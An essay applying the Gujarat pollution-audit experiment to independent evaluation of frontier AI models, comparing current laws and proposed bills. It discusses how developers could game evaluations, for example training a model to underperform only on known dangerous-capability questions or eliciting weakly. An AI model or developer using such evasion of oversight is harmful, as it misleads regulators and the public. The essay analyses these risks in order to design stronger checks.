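Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. AI companies could pay a fixed levy into a fund that pays evaluators a set rate whatever they find. The money can still come from the industry being inspected, as it does in Gujarat's current scheme.

Random assignment is harder for AI because there are few evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and a group that can test for help with biological weapons may know little about hacking. After excluding groups with conflicts of interest, the organiser might have only two or three to choose from. Even a random draw from so few would stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's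 business. This applies to AI companies, since METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to study a single question.

The accuracy bonus may not work at all for AI evaluations. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures, so a gap between their readings suggested an error or a false report. When METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, the answer ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on which reasonable assumptions were used. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team on a question like that, their safest strategy would be to guess the second team's answer, and both teams could settle on the conventional one.

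A bonus for demonstrated capabilities would be safer. If an evaluator shows that a model can break into a hardened network, another team can repeat the attack. A failed attempt is harder to confirm, so the second team should try to beat the first team's score with better scaffolds and more attempts.

The cost of a recheck depends on what has to be repeated. UK AISI and its partner spent five months building the Zero Energy network, but a typical successful run on it by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so repeating such a test is cheap. Repeating METR's interviews and data analysis at Anthropic would cost nearly as much as the original work. In Gujarat, the whole reform, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment, cost an estimated $1,300 per plant.

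Random rechecks are also less reliable when there are few assessments. If six companies each had one assessment a year and a second team had a 20 percent chance of repeating each, there would be a 26 percent chance (0.8^6) that none would be repeated that year. Rechecking a few randomly chosen parts of every assessment would make more sense than repeating one assessment in five.

### The rules already on the books

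CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The three main sets of rules all leave the choice of evaluator to the company.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders run evaluations. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. The company appoints the evaluators and reports the results to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary.

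The AI Act itself provides something closer to Gujarat's rechecks. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. Unlike private evaluators, an evaluator appointed by the Commission wouldn't need the company's goodwill to get access.

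California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require less. While both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described their shared core as requiring major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. California's law makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their assessments but doesn't require them to use any. Neither state's law sets an automatic consequence for a bad test result. A company breaks the law by hiding incidents, making false statements or ignoring its own published plan. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts penalties under the state laws at $1 million to $3 million.

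### An auditor for the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes the most detailed private scheme. Auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, and state how much confidence readers can place in the result. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. At Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. At Level 4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to reach Levels 3 and 4.

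Brundage and colleagues would let private auditors compete for work but would require them to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they moved to or from the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The company's board and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and the public might get a redacted version. Every finding would lapse once its assumptions no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

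Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. This resembles Gujarat's rechecks, but it doesn't change who hires the auditor. American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt compulsory rotation of auditors in 2002, although three former heads of the securities regulator had testified for it. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other groups that would gain business from the scheme.

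Under the scheme, a bad audit does not automatically stop a release. The scheme relies partly on customers and insurers, and calls for governments, for example, to require audits of the AI systems they buy. This gives companies a reason to seek an audit, but also to want an easy one.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the proposals share a plan for a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and power for the government to block dangerous models. The table compares them with the other rules and schemes.

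| Rule or proposal | Who tests | What a bad result can lead to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The company and outsiders it appoints | Under the AI Act, restriction or withdrawal of the model | Voluntary; the Act is law |
| California's SB 53 | The company; outsiders optional | Nothing automatic | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company; outsiders optional | Nothing automatic | In force from January 1, 2027 |
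| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Accredited private auditors | A critical report to the board and sometimes to regulators | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary blocks release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release | Introduced in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government blocks the model | Revised bill, not passed |

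None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan one, with a single Republican backer. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925, had sponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it required independent audits and incident reports, and its duties varied with the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation says that version would have overridden new state laws on outside auditing. The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone but sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who sponsored the first version, hasn't formally joined the revised one.

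Supporters of the July bill liked its reliance on private verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the policy group Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. Gujarat's audit market was also competitive, and competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. Holding verifiers responsible for outcomes is meant to prevent this, but a disaster that an evaluator should have foreseen may come years later or never. Competition would be safer if verifiers competed for accreditation and an outside body then assigned them to companies.

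The SAFE AI Act would avoid a market for auditors by placing government staff inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. The companies could not choose or dismiss these evaluators. The regulator could also limit how fast the capabilities of a developer's models grow and require human oversight of AI research.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with roughly five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. The practical difficulty is capacity. The paper warns that a requirement for approval before release binds developers only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. An agency that falls behind must either approve models without testing them properly or delay models it has no reason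 to think are dangerous.

### Test tasks that the developer can't predict

An independent evaluator can still get a misleading result if the developer knows what is in the test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard analyse this as a game. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer, who may know others, trains its model to get the best expected score.

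Suppose four abilities matter equally and the evaluator can test two of them. If it publishes the list, the developer works on those two. If it keeps the list secret and draws a task at random, a developer who thinks all four are equally likely to appear will work on all four, including the two the evaluator can't test. The researchers prove that a fixed, published test can't guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's list is incomplete. With a secret random task, the loss is at most 4*Bd*, where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task and *d* is the distance between what the developer expects in the test and what matters to society. If the two match exactly, *d* and the loss are both zero.

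Secrecy becomes less effective as developers see more tasks. In the researchers' model, the upper limit on the loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number of possible tasks. If there are 400 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals ten per round, this fraction reaches one half after 40 rounds. If the evaluator reveals one per round, it reaches only 9 percent in the same time, but a score based on a single task is very noisy.

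The remedy is to keep finding and filling gaps in the test, for instance by studying incidents that earlier tests failed to predict. In simulations based on the scores of 48 AI models, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating them slowly. Truong and colleagues observe that this is the default for many benchmarks.

Developers want a high score on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and usually want a low one on a dangerous capability evaluation, but much the same reasoning for keeping the questions secret applies to both. A developer who doesn't know the questions can't train the model to fail only those, and has to remove the ability much more broadly, which is what the public wants. But secrecy doesn't protect against weak elicitation, because a tester can make too little effort to draw out the model's abilities on a secret question as easily as on a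 published one.

Keeping the tasks secret is also difficult. An evaluator that runs them on the company's servers is sending them to the company, so it would need a binding agreement that nobody there stores or reads them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests can reduce public accountability, since outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair. An evaluator could publish each task and the results when it retires the task. If it replaces tasks quickly, developers learn little about the next test from the old ones.

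### Government evaluators have bosses too

Replacing company-chosen auditors with government staff removes pressure from the company but adds political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, an independent AI centre within the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, but it matters for all three proposals because each would put its regulator in the Commerce Department.

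Political pressure could push results either way. A government anxious to stay ahead of China might want a reassuring result for an American model, and a government feuding with a company might welcome an alarming one. In several of Campbell's examples, including Nixon's crime figures and the body counts in Vietnam, officials distorted measures for political ends, with no private company involved.

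Gujarat's software is a partial defence, because it prevents both officials and plants from choosing the auditor. Lawmakers could also require evaluators to publish their conclusion before the Commerce Secretary rules on a release. The Secretary could still overrule them, but everyone would know. A randomly assigned private evaluator working alongside the government team would also help, since the White House and the company won't always want the same answer.

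### Higher stakes need stronger checks

If a test can block a release, the penalty for cheating on it has to be very large. Suppose a false pass is worth *G* to a company, and a recheck has a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If exposure costs the company the gain plus a penalty *L*, cheating pays on average if 0.8*G* is greater than 0.2*L*, so the penalty must be at least four times the gain. For a release worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to be at least $4 billion, but California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Even a huge penalty would do little about the more common problem of weak elicitation, which can rarely be proved to be cheating, whereas better rechecks would help with both problems.

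The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that heavy use of a measure need not corrupt it as badly as Campbell feared. The stakes were already high before the reform. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten, and false reports were widespread when plants chose their own auditors. The reform kept the same penalties but changed how auditors were hired, paid and checked, and false reports fell by 80 percent. But these were small and medium-sized factories, each with less than about $2 million in capital. An AI company can offer an evaluator far more, including a career, and Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat the rechecking staff might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

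Heavy penalties can also lead companies to avoid the test. About 30 percent of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, and the researchers found signs that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. An AI company that feared a bad result could use a model only internally, which is a good reason for a law to cover internal use too, as the SAFE AI Act would.

Most of that bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait, but lawmakers could use part of it to run an experiment like Gujarat's. There are too few AI companies to divide into two groups, so the experiment could randomize individual tests instead. For each new model, the company would choose the evaluator for half of the tests, and an outside body would assign one for the rest. A second team would recheck a sample from each half.
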